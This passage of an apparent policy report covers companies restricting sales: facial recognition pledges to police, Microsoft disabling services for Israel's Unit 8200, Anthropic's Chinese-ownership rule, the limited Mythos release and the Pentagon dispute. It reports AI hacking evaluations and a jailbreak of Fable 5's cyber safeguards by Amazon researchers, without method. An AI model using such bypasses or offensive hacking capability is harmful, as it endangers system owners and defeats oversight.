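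The specialist that drew most attention was Clearview AI, a New York start-up. Police databases usually hold booking or driving licence photographs, but Clearview had copied more than three billion pictures from Facebook, YouTube and other websites without asking the people in them. An officer could upload a photograph of a stranger and get links to the pages where that face appeared. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using Clearview within the past year, so it already had many police customers when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that the database held 30 billion images and that the company had run nearly a million searches for US police. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a new contract with Clearview worth several million dollars in September 2025.

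The withdrawals ended some police use. The Washington County sheriff's office suspended its Rekognition searches after Amazon's announcement. But nobody keeps a national count of police searches, so the withdrawals' effect on the total is unknown. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agents in the Justice and Homeland Security departments ran about 63,000 searches through outside services between October 2019 and March 2022. The services included Clearview, Thorn and Marinus Analytics, and the last two were among the three organisations Amazon had named in its exemption. Some facial recognition for federal investigators may therefore have run on Rekognition throughout the moratorium, with Amazon's permission. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after false matches.

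### What the companies sold afterwards

Amazon's pause was narrower than announced. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found Rekognition in a Justice Department list of AI projects. The FBI planned to use it to search images and videos for "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information", according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. The entry did not mention facial recognition, and the FBI declined to say whether it could use that feature. Amazon called it "false" to suggest that it had relaxed the moratorium, which it said had only ever covered face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations. The original announcement contained no such limit. In archived copies of Amazon's terms, Computer Weekly first found the words "criminal investigations" on 26 June 2020, sixteen days after the announcement.

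The moratorium, which exempts finding missing persons, was still in the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, after an update on 11 May 2026. The same terms set rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must review a match before anyone acts on it, and the agency must publicly disclose its use. Sustained surveillance of one person needs an independent review, such as a court order, except in an emergency. These rules would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every such agency. The terms also don't define "police department" and use an FBI statement as a model disclosure, so Amazon seems to have left room for federal investigators.

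Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, has alleged in a British lawsuit that the company sold Rekognition to UK police. Amazon says it has kept its word on police use of the software, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

IBM returned to the field in Britain. The Verge and the newsroom Liberty Investigates reported in August 2023 that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office, the British interior ministry, for a biometrics platform that would match fingerprints and faces for immigration officials and police. IBM replied that it still offered no general-purpose facial recognition. It said the platform compared suspects with stored photographs and could not take in video, which scanning a crowd would normally require. That is consistent with the wording of Krishna's 2020 letter, but few of the letter's readers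 would have guessed that IBM might later build face matching that a government would share with police.

Microsoft made its policy stricter and more exact. In 2022, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that customers would have to apply for access and state their purpose. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* describes a later rule that bars police forces anywhere in the world from using the OpenAI models Microsoft hosts for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings. Microsoft's documentation bars US police departments from its face recognition services altogether. The ban in Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* covers any "state or local police department", which leaves out federal agencies. Emails obtained by the ACLU show that Microsoft had pitched facial recognition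 to one such agency, the Drug Enforcement Administration, before 2020. No sale to a US police department since the pledge has come to light.

### Waiting for Congress

Smith argued in Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police* that the public would be no safer if responsible companies ceded the market to firms "not prepared to take a stand". He tied Microsoft's withdrawal to a law because, he argued, only Congress could bind every supplier.

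The Democrats' police reform bill, which was already before Congress, would have limited federal use of facial recognition and banned its use with police body cameras, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*. The House passed the bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never did. Separate bills for a federal moratorium also failed, and Congress has not passed a law on police use of facial recognition.

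The companies' condition seems unlikely to have put pressure on Congress. Police departments could buy elsewhere, so lawmakers who did nothing faced no shortage and no complaints from police chiefs. The condition may also have given the companies a reason to prefer a permissive law, since any adequate law would let them resume sales. Washington State passed such a law in March 2020, before the pledges. It let police use facial recognition subject to testing, public reports and, for continuous surveillance, usually a warrant. Microsoft supported the law, and a state senator who worked there sponsored it. The state's ACLU branch opposed it and wanted a moratorium. The ACLU's Northern California branch welcomed Amazon's one-year pause but asked for a blanket ban, and when Amazon extended the pause, the ACLU (2021) called for an end to police use whichever company supplied the technology.

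The condition kept Microsoft's ban in force by default. Amazon's pause would have lapsed after one year, but the company extended it without setting a new deadline. Because Congress never acted, promises that both companies presented as temporary have lasted more than six years.

States and cities did legislate, some before the companies withdrew. San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, followed that year. Boston and Portland, Oregon, passed bans in the months after the withdrawals, and Vermont stopped almost all police use in October 2020. In 2021 Maine limited its use to serious crimes and a few other purposes, and Maryland restricted it in 2024. Some limits were also temporary. Virginia replaced a near-ban with a permissive law after a year, New Orleans loosened its ban in 2022, and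 California's ban on facial recognition in body cameras expired at the start of 2023.

In 2020, the ACLU sued Clearview under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent. In the May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its face database to most private businesses nationwide and, for five years, to state and local police in Illinois, though police in other states could keep using it.

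## Microsoft ends some services to an Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for one unit of Israel's defence ministry but kept the ministry as a customer for everything else. The unit, Unit 8200, intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States. It had been renting space on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform. This restriction was narrower than Microsoft's police ban, which withheld one product from a whole class of customers.

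### "A million calls an hour"

The Guardian published the story on 6 August 2025 with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the reporters spoke to 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained leaked Microsoft documents.

The project was the idea of Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021. As an intelligence officer in 2015, he had faced a wave of stabbings and car attacks, many of them by Palestinian teenagers unknown to the security services. Sariel later wrote that traditional intelligence was helpless against an attacker who might not know a day in advance that he would strike. An officer who served under him described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time".

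The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it classed as suspects. In late 2021 Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and engineers from both sides then built a separate area of Azure for the unit, where it began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Israeli sources said the goal was "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military was keeping 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, enough for about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft had expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

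Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it found the excuse in the recordings.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The Israeli military said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had. That statement seems inconsistent with what Microsoft reported seven weeks later.

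### Why the first review found no breach

In May 2025, after press reports and complaints from staff, Microsoft (2025) had already announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. Microsoft conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on the government cloud that other companies provided.

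These blind spots don't explain why the first review missed the recordings, which were on Microsoft's own servers. The second review relied on Microsoft's business records, most of which presumably already existed in May. The first reviewers may have missed the recordings partly because they were looking for something else, evidence that the military used Microsoft's products to target or harm people. Microsoft said in August that the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations".

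According to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, some of Microsoft's staff in Israel were veterans of Unit 8200 and appeared to understand what the storage was for. The institute thinks the review cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least". If so, the review's weakness was that it relied on the people who ran the account to report on it.

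### A finding without reading the files

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consultancy, to investigate the new allegations. Nobody looked at the ministry's data, because Microsoft promises customers privacy and does not open their files in this kind of investigation. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had used the company's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. An investigator can learn from such records how much storage a customer rents and where, which AI services it pays for, and what the account staff wrote to each other about what the customer used them for, but not what a recording contains or what an analyst did with it.

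Smith announced on 25 September that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Much of the coverage went further than Smith did. AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had determined Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians.

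Microsoft could disable the services without proving that the Israeli defense ministry had misused them. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that the ministry had bought them on standard commercial terms, including an acceptable use policy and a code of conduct for AI. These terms require human oversight and access controls, and they prohibit uses that facilitate mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft told the ministry which subscriptions it was disabling and invited it to show that its use had complied with the terms. Microsoft has not reported receiving any evidence of compliance.

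Microsoft could enforce its usage policy after the fact, on circumstantial evidence, because it was entitled to interpret the policy. The Israeli military says that it operates within international law and that its agreements with companies are legally supervised. Under an "any lawful use" clause, Microsoft would have had to dispute that position before objecting. But the company's discretion also makes its decision hard for outsiders to check. Microsoft has not published Covington's full findings or a list of the services it disabled.

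### Where the data went

The unit had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, summarising the Guardian, reports that the unit hastily moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre after the August story. Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* puts the move within days of publication. Sources said the destination might be Amazon Web Services, but this is unconfirmed because neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered questions about it.

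*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites unnamed military officials who told Israeli news outlets that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, and that the army's operational capabilities had suffered no damage. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but the unit did have seven weeks' warning, which was ample time to prepare.

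Other military customers seem to have responded by moving away from Microsoft. According to estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* (May 2026), defence units had recently moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. Some of this would have happened anyway, because Israel was already encouraging public bodies to switch to those two companies under the Nimbus contract.

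### Protests, dismissals and the Israeli office

Employees had been campaigning against the contracts since 2024 through a group called No Azure for Apartheid. In May 2025 a Microsoft engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual developer conference, shouting at him to show "how Microsoft is killing Palestinians". In July, 60 investors holding $80 million of Microsoft shares asked for a review of how the company monitors customers who misuse its AI. In August protesters got into Smith's office, and Microsoft fired two of the employees involved.

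IHRB concludes that Microsoft acted because of outside journalism and the legal review that followed, not internal criticism. The timing supports this, since more than a year of protest had produced only the earlier review that cleared the company. Insiders still mattered, because the journalists relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and said some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments.

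The investigation continued into 2026 and spread to other Israeli units. Globes reports that a team from headquarters went to Israel and questioned the country manager, Alon Haimovich, about a claim that local management had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Headquarters was also worried about legal exposure in Europe, where the servers were. Haimovich left in May, as did several managers in the Israeli office's governance department, and Microsoft temporarily put the office under its French subsidiary. The company's announcement praised Haimovich's results and did not cite the investigation as a reason for his departure. The National (2026) reports that No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of trying to cover up its actions.

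Protest within the company has continued. In July 2026 the Israeli news site Ynet reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to use their power as the people who build its technology.

### The new checks

Microsoft closed the inquiry in early June 2026 and announced changes in five areas:

- a stronger human rights review before it signs contracts for national security work;
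- a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of its usage policies, and of how they apply when a project grows or a conflict breaks out;
- more guidance for employees on what the policies mean in practice and when to escalate a question;
- a channel called "Trusted Technology Review", already open, through which employees can report misuse anonymously.

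The item on clearances is probably more important than it looks. An employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a project is for but be legally unable to tell headquarters, in which case a review based on interviews will fail even if everyone is honest. The periodic reviews address another weakness, since a contract that looked harmless when Microsoft signed it could come to involve harmful uses as the customer's needs changed.

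None of the changes lets Microsoft see what customers do with its services. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that nobody examined the contents of the military data and that the company's final report leaves out the departures in Israel. Microsoft will still depend on employees, journalists and campaigners to tell it about misuse.

### Too narrow and too late

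Human rights groups mostly welcomed the cut-off and called for further action. EFF, a digital rights organisation, called it a positive step and urged Google and Amazon to do at least the same. Amnesty International wanted Microsoft to examine all its Israeli contracts for surveillance and AI equipment. In May 2026 both groups joined a letter asking the company to publish its findings and suspend any business tied to serious human rights abuses.

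They argue that Microsoft disabled the services the Guardian had exposed but continued to supply a military whose other uses of its services it cannot see. A complaint filed in the Netherlands on 7 December 2026 gives this some support. Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026) reports that the campaign groups The Rights Forum and Ekō asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft for hosting Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care, prayer or family visits. Permit holders must prove they have returned to the West Bank by sending a selfie with their phone's location switched on.

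The evidence came from a whistleblower at Microsoft. According to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*, Amnesty's technical staff confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's Dutch cloud. The groups also say the app could track people around the clock, but they do not claim to have proved that anyone uses it to do so. Microsoft said it took the allegations seriously and would answer the regulator's questions. It also said that it does not monitor customers' workloads, for data protection reasons, and that all customers must follow its terms. The regulator has yet to rule, but Microsoft is in much the same position as in August 2025, because outsiders have again described a use in its own data centre that it had not reported.

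### The case against cutting off an ally

Israel's defenders can argue that the programme existed to stop attackers who were not yet suspects, which surveillance limited to suspects cannot do. The Hamas attack of October 2023 killed about 1,200 people, and Israel was at war when Microsoft withdrew the services. On this view, a foreign company that had not looked at the data overrode a government's judgement about how to protect its citizens.

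Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford who once worked for Israel's deputy state attorney, does not oppose the decision but takes this concern seriously. He argues that a company holding a security agency's data must be extraordinarily cautious before cutting off access, and that if this becomes common, agencies in many countries may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones. He also questions how far the principle extends, because if Microsoft objects to the surveillance programme itself, and not just to hosting it, it should arguably worry about the unit's use of Word, Excel and Windows too. He suggests that American lawmakers consider whether their government should have a say in such decisions.

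He still thinks suppliers can be a useful check. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and Unit 8200 had a strong incentive to collect more data after failing to foresee the October attack. The programme had been running for well over a year by then, so that failure also weakens the strongest claims for it, although the programme may have prevented smaller attacks.

If the officials are right that the army lost no capability, ending the services neither endangered Israelis nor protected Palestinians from surveillance.

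### Ending one use and keeping the customer

Microsoft could end this use because it ran the servers and its contract let it judge what counted as a violation. It also sold the services as separate subscriptions, so it could disable some without affecting the rest. Anthropic has none of these technical advantages once its models are on classified military systems. Microsoft was the first American technology company known to have withdrawn services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began, and its decision showed that a supplier can enforce standard terms against the armed forces of a close US ally.

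The cut-off seems to have done little to prevent the surveillance. The unit had other suppliers, and one source told +972 Magazine that buying its own servers would have cost significantly less than using Microsoft's. If the recordings did go to Amazon, future objections may be harder to act on, because Amazon's Nimbus contract reportedly forbids it from denying service to particular government bodies. The cut-off also gave other governments a reason to demand similar clauses.

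There is no public sign that the ministry changed its conduct to satisfy Microsoft, even though keeping a customer is supposed to preserve some influence over it. Keeping the relationship did allow Microsoft to examine how other Israeli units used its services, but the company has announced no further cut-offs as a result.

The commercial cost of ending the services is hard to separate from the effects of losing Nimbus. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) describes Microsoft's image in Israel as being at a low in August, when it hired a new country manager from the chipmaker Nvidia. The ministry's contract is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to renew it on a smaller scale. A contract mostly for desktop software would give Microsoft little leverage over how Unit 8200 collects intelligence.

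## Anthropic's limits on who may buy its models

Microsoft learned from a newspaper what Unit 8200 was storing on its servers. A supplier that expects to see little of what its customers do can try to choose them more carefully, and Anthropic has made two large decisions of this kind. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies controlled from China. In April 2026 it limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability.

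### The rule on Chinese ownership

Anthropic's terms already barred the use of its models in China and some other countries, but companies based there could still buy access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from one of these unsupported regions, wherever it operates. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there, such as a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*, a summary of a Financial Times report. The Decoder reported that it also covers companies controlled from Russia, Iran and North Korea.

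Anthropic mainly argued that governments like China's can legally compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The company may be unable to refuse, whatever its managers want and wherever its offices are. A subsidiary with access to Claude could build products that end up serving the military. It could also train its parent's models on Claude's outputs, a technique called distillation, to improve them and "compete globally" with American and allied companies.

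Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic had recently announced annualised revenue of more than $5 billion, so the loss was perhaps a few per cent of its sales. Outsiders can't check the executive's estimate, but if it is roughly right, Anthropic gave up far more than Google did when it let a $9 million contract lapse in 2018.

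### Checking locations and checking owners

In June 2024, OpenAI told Chinese developers that it would start blocking their access in July, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. OpenAI had never officially offered ChatGPT in China, but developers there were building its models into their own apps through the API. OpenAI was enforcing its existing list of supported places, which, as Lu explains in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, leaves out mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Because OpenAI blocked traffic by location, a Chinese group's office in Paris could presumably still connect, but Anthropic's later rule excludes that office too.

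A supplier that checks locations sees only the last computer to forward a request. Before OpenAI's block, people in China reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks and third-party apps, and developers used proxies and servers abroad, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*. Checking ownership requires knowing who the customer really is. A reseller can open an account in a permitted country and pass on requests from people the supplier never deals with, and a subsidiary can look like a local business until somebody traces its shareholders. Large companies with lawyers will mostly obey the rule. It is probably weakest against buyers secretly working for an intelligence service, whom Anthropic most wants to exclude.

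### What Chinese companies used instead

Chinese suppliers treated the American restrictions as a sales opportunity. When OpenAI sent its notices in 2024, Alibaba and the start-up Zhipu, now called Z.ai, publicly invited developers to switch to their models. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), the absence of American products spurred the growth of models from Alibaba and Baidu. By October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own machines, so no supplier can cut off a user afterwards.

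*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, tracks how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Its figures cover open-weight models from any country, but the leading ones are Chinese. Two government bodies have also estimated the gap. They are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

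| Source | Period | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | General ability | about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |

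The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. They show no clear widening of the gap since Anthropic's rule took effect, although the gap might have been narrower without the rule. American limits on chip exports have probably mattered more than any one company's terms of service. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text on the testing site Arena and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June.

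The rule achieves fairly little of its aim. A Chinese military unit can still sort intercepted messages with a downloaded model on its own servers, where nobody outside can watch. It misses only the last few months of progress. Those months could matter a good deal in hacking, where a slightly better model may find a way into a system that the previous one could not. They matter much less for translation or routine analysis. Anthropic also turns away Chinese-owned companies that have nothing to do with the military.

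### Commercial and political motives

The rule served Anthropic's commercial interests too, since its announcement listed competition from Chinese companies among the dangers. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the chief executives of American AI companies would have little reason to lobby Washington against open-weight models unless they saw a serious competitive threat. The rule also fitted the politics of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had publicly called for technology sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

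These motives are hard to separate from the security ones, because a Chinese company that distils Claude becomes a stronger competitor to Anthropic and also gives the Chinese state access to a stronger model. The lost revenue counts against the view that Anthropic acted purely out of self-interest, though a company might sacrifice a few per cent of sales to slow its rivals. If Anthropic hoped to win favour in Washington, it didn't work for long, because the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk within six months.

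Anthropic was more flexible about whose investment it would accept. In July 2025 WIRED reported on a memo in which Amodei told employees that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was not thrilled about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the front of the field if its competitors took that money and it took none. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He still opposed building large AI data centres in the region, because they would give authoritarian governments direct control over computing power. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced on 2 September 2025,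 two days before it published the rule on Chinese ownership.

Taking Gulf investment differs from selling to Chinese companies because a shareholder with a small stake receives profits and perhaps some influence, while a customer receives the model. However, Amodei's argument for taking Gulf money was that the investors would otherwise fund somebody else and Anthropic would fall behind. The same argument would have supported selling to Chinese companies, which could also go elsewhere, but Anthropic rejected it in that case.

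### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose skill at programming also made it very good at breaking into software. A hacker needs to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner would not allow. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of flaws the software's makers did not know about.

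In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and set off no alarms, so the result shows that the model can attack small, badly protected systems, but not how it would do against well-protected ones.

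Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners included the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced that, after talks with the US government and others, Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet its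 security requirements.

These criteria are sensible, but a private company was choosing who could fix their software first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the launch partners, also sell Anthropic's models through their clouds. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing reached about 200.

### How large the jump was

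Some security specialists suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measure how well a model writes exploits, and Epoch concluded that the improvement in that skill was clear.

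The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Glasswing had also funded much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch thought the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Epoch still expected that if such a model became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

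### How soon rivals caught up

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. A later version, which Glasswing partners received, completed it in 6. So a competitor was selling a model close to Mythos Preview in ability within weeks, though Epoch found Mythos Preview much better at writing exploits.

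OpenAI, by contrast, sold GPT-5.5 to customers generally and, in May, began offering vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, as Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes. Sceptics took the absence of a cyber catastrophe afterwards as evidence that Anthropic had been too cautious. It is some evidence, but GPT-5.5 was the weaker model, and OpenAI's restrictions may have helped prevent one.

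Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement on 9 June. It released one new model in two forms, Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone else. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that classifiers on Fable 5 look for dangerous hacking requests and block them. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Only a week earlier, it had written that, as far as it knew, no developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready when it wrote this, but the statement still fits poorly with a general release a week later.

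Soon after the release, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite the safeguards, and on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It found in its own tests that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

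Chinese developers were slower to catch up in hacking than in general ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The model was also given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It never wrote an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, while the best models did so about 20 times. But Kimi K3 did complete the network attack once in ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview first did. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

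Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and borrowed part of Anthropic's approach. It gave selected security partners early access and withheld the model's parameters for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control the model once people could download it.

### What a delay can buy

A delay works if defenders use the time. Anthropic's lasted nine weeks, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5, and partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly that period. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and Anthropic described checking, reporting and patching as the new bottleneck. Even publishing a fix carries a risk. In October, Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned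 them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

The value of a standing exclusion depends on how much better the supplier's newest model is than the excluded buyer's best alternative, so the supplier must keep improving its models to preserve that value. The supplier loses revenue every year, and its competitors in the excluded country gain customers whose money can fund their research. In return, the supplier keeps its newest model away from buyers it distrusts, at least those who obey the rule, and avoids helping them directly even when they can get help elsewhere.

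Anthropic now sells Fable 5.2 to the general public but not to Chinese-controlled companies, and it offers *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, only to vetted organisations. The vetting has therefore continued beyond the original delay, but it cannot keep similar abilities scarce for long. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, they should reach the level of Mythos Preview around the end of 2026, or somewhat later because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend.

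## Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause

Anthropic had sought out the American military as a customer and wanted to keep it. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, largely through Palantir. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first developer of leading AI models to put them on the government's classified networks.

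The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, much of which is undisputed, in its August 2026 order. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. The two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, followed in July 2025, and in August the GSA arranged access to Claude Gov for all three branches of government. The looser military usage policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department did not treat those bans as a security risk during those years.

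In 2025, Anthropic's rules on surveillance hindered law enforcement work at the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and by September this had brought the company into conflict with the Trump administration. Relations were already poor. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in the 2024 election, and Anthropic had hired several officials from the Biden administration. In October David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. It is not known how much this affected the military contract, but it probably made each side slower to believe the other's assurances.

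### The January memo

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic that it would first have to drop every usage restriction and let the military, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". From 4 December Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and they exchanged drafts of contract language.

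On 9 January 2026, Hegseth turned this demand on one supplier into a rule for all of them. The rule takes up part of one sentence in a six-page strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) that is mostly about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. One of his seven flagship projects was to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it). He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning those of using models that do not reliably do what people intend.

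The memo made a compromise harder because Michael could no longer grant Anthropic an exception without departing from the secretary's written order, and other suppliers could have asked for the same terms. There was still time to negotiate, since the 180 days ran until 8 July.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In a CBS News interview cited by PPC Land, Amodei estimated that 98 to 99% of the military's uses were not in dispute. That percentage doesn't measure how much the remaining uses matter.

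### The limit on autonomous weapons

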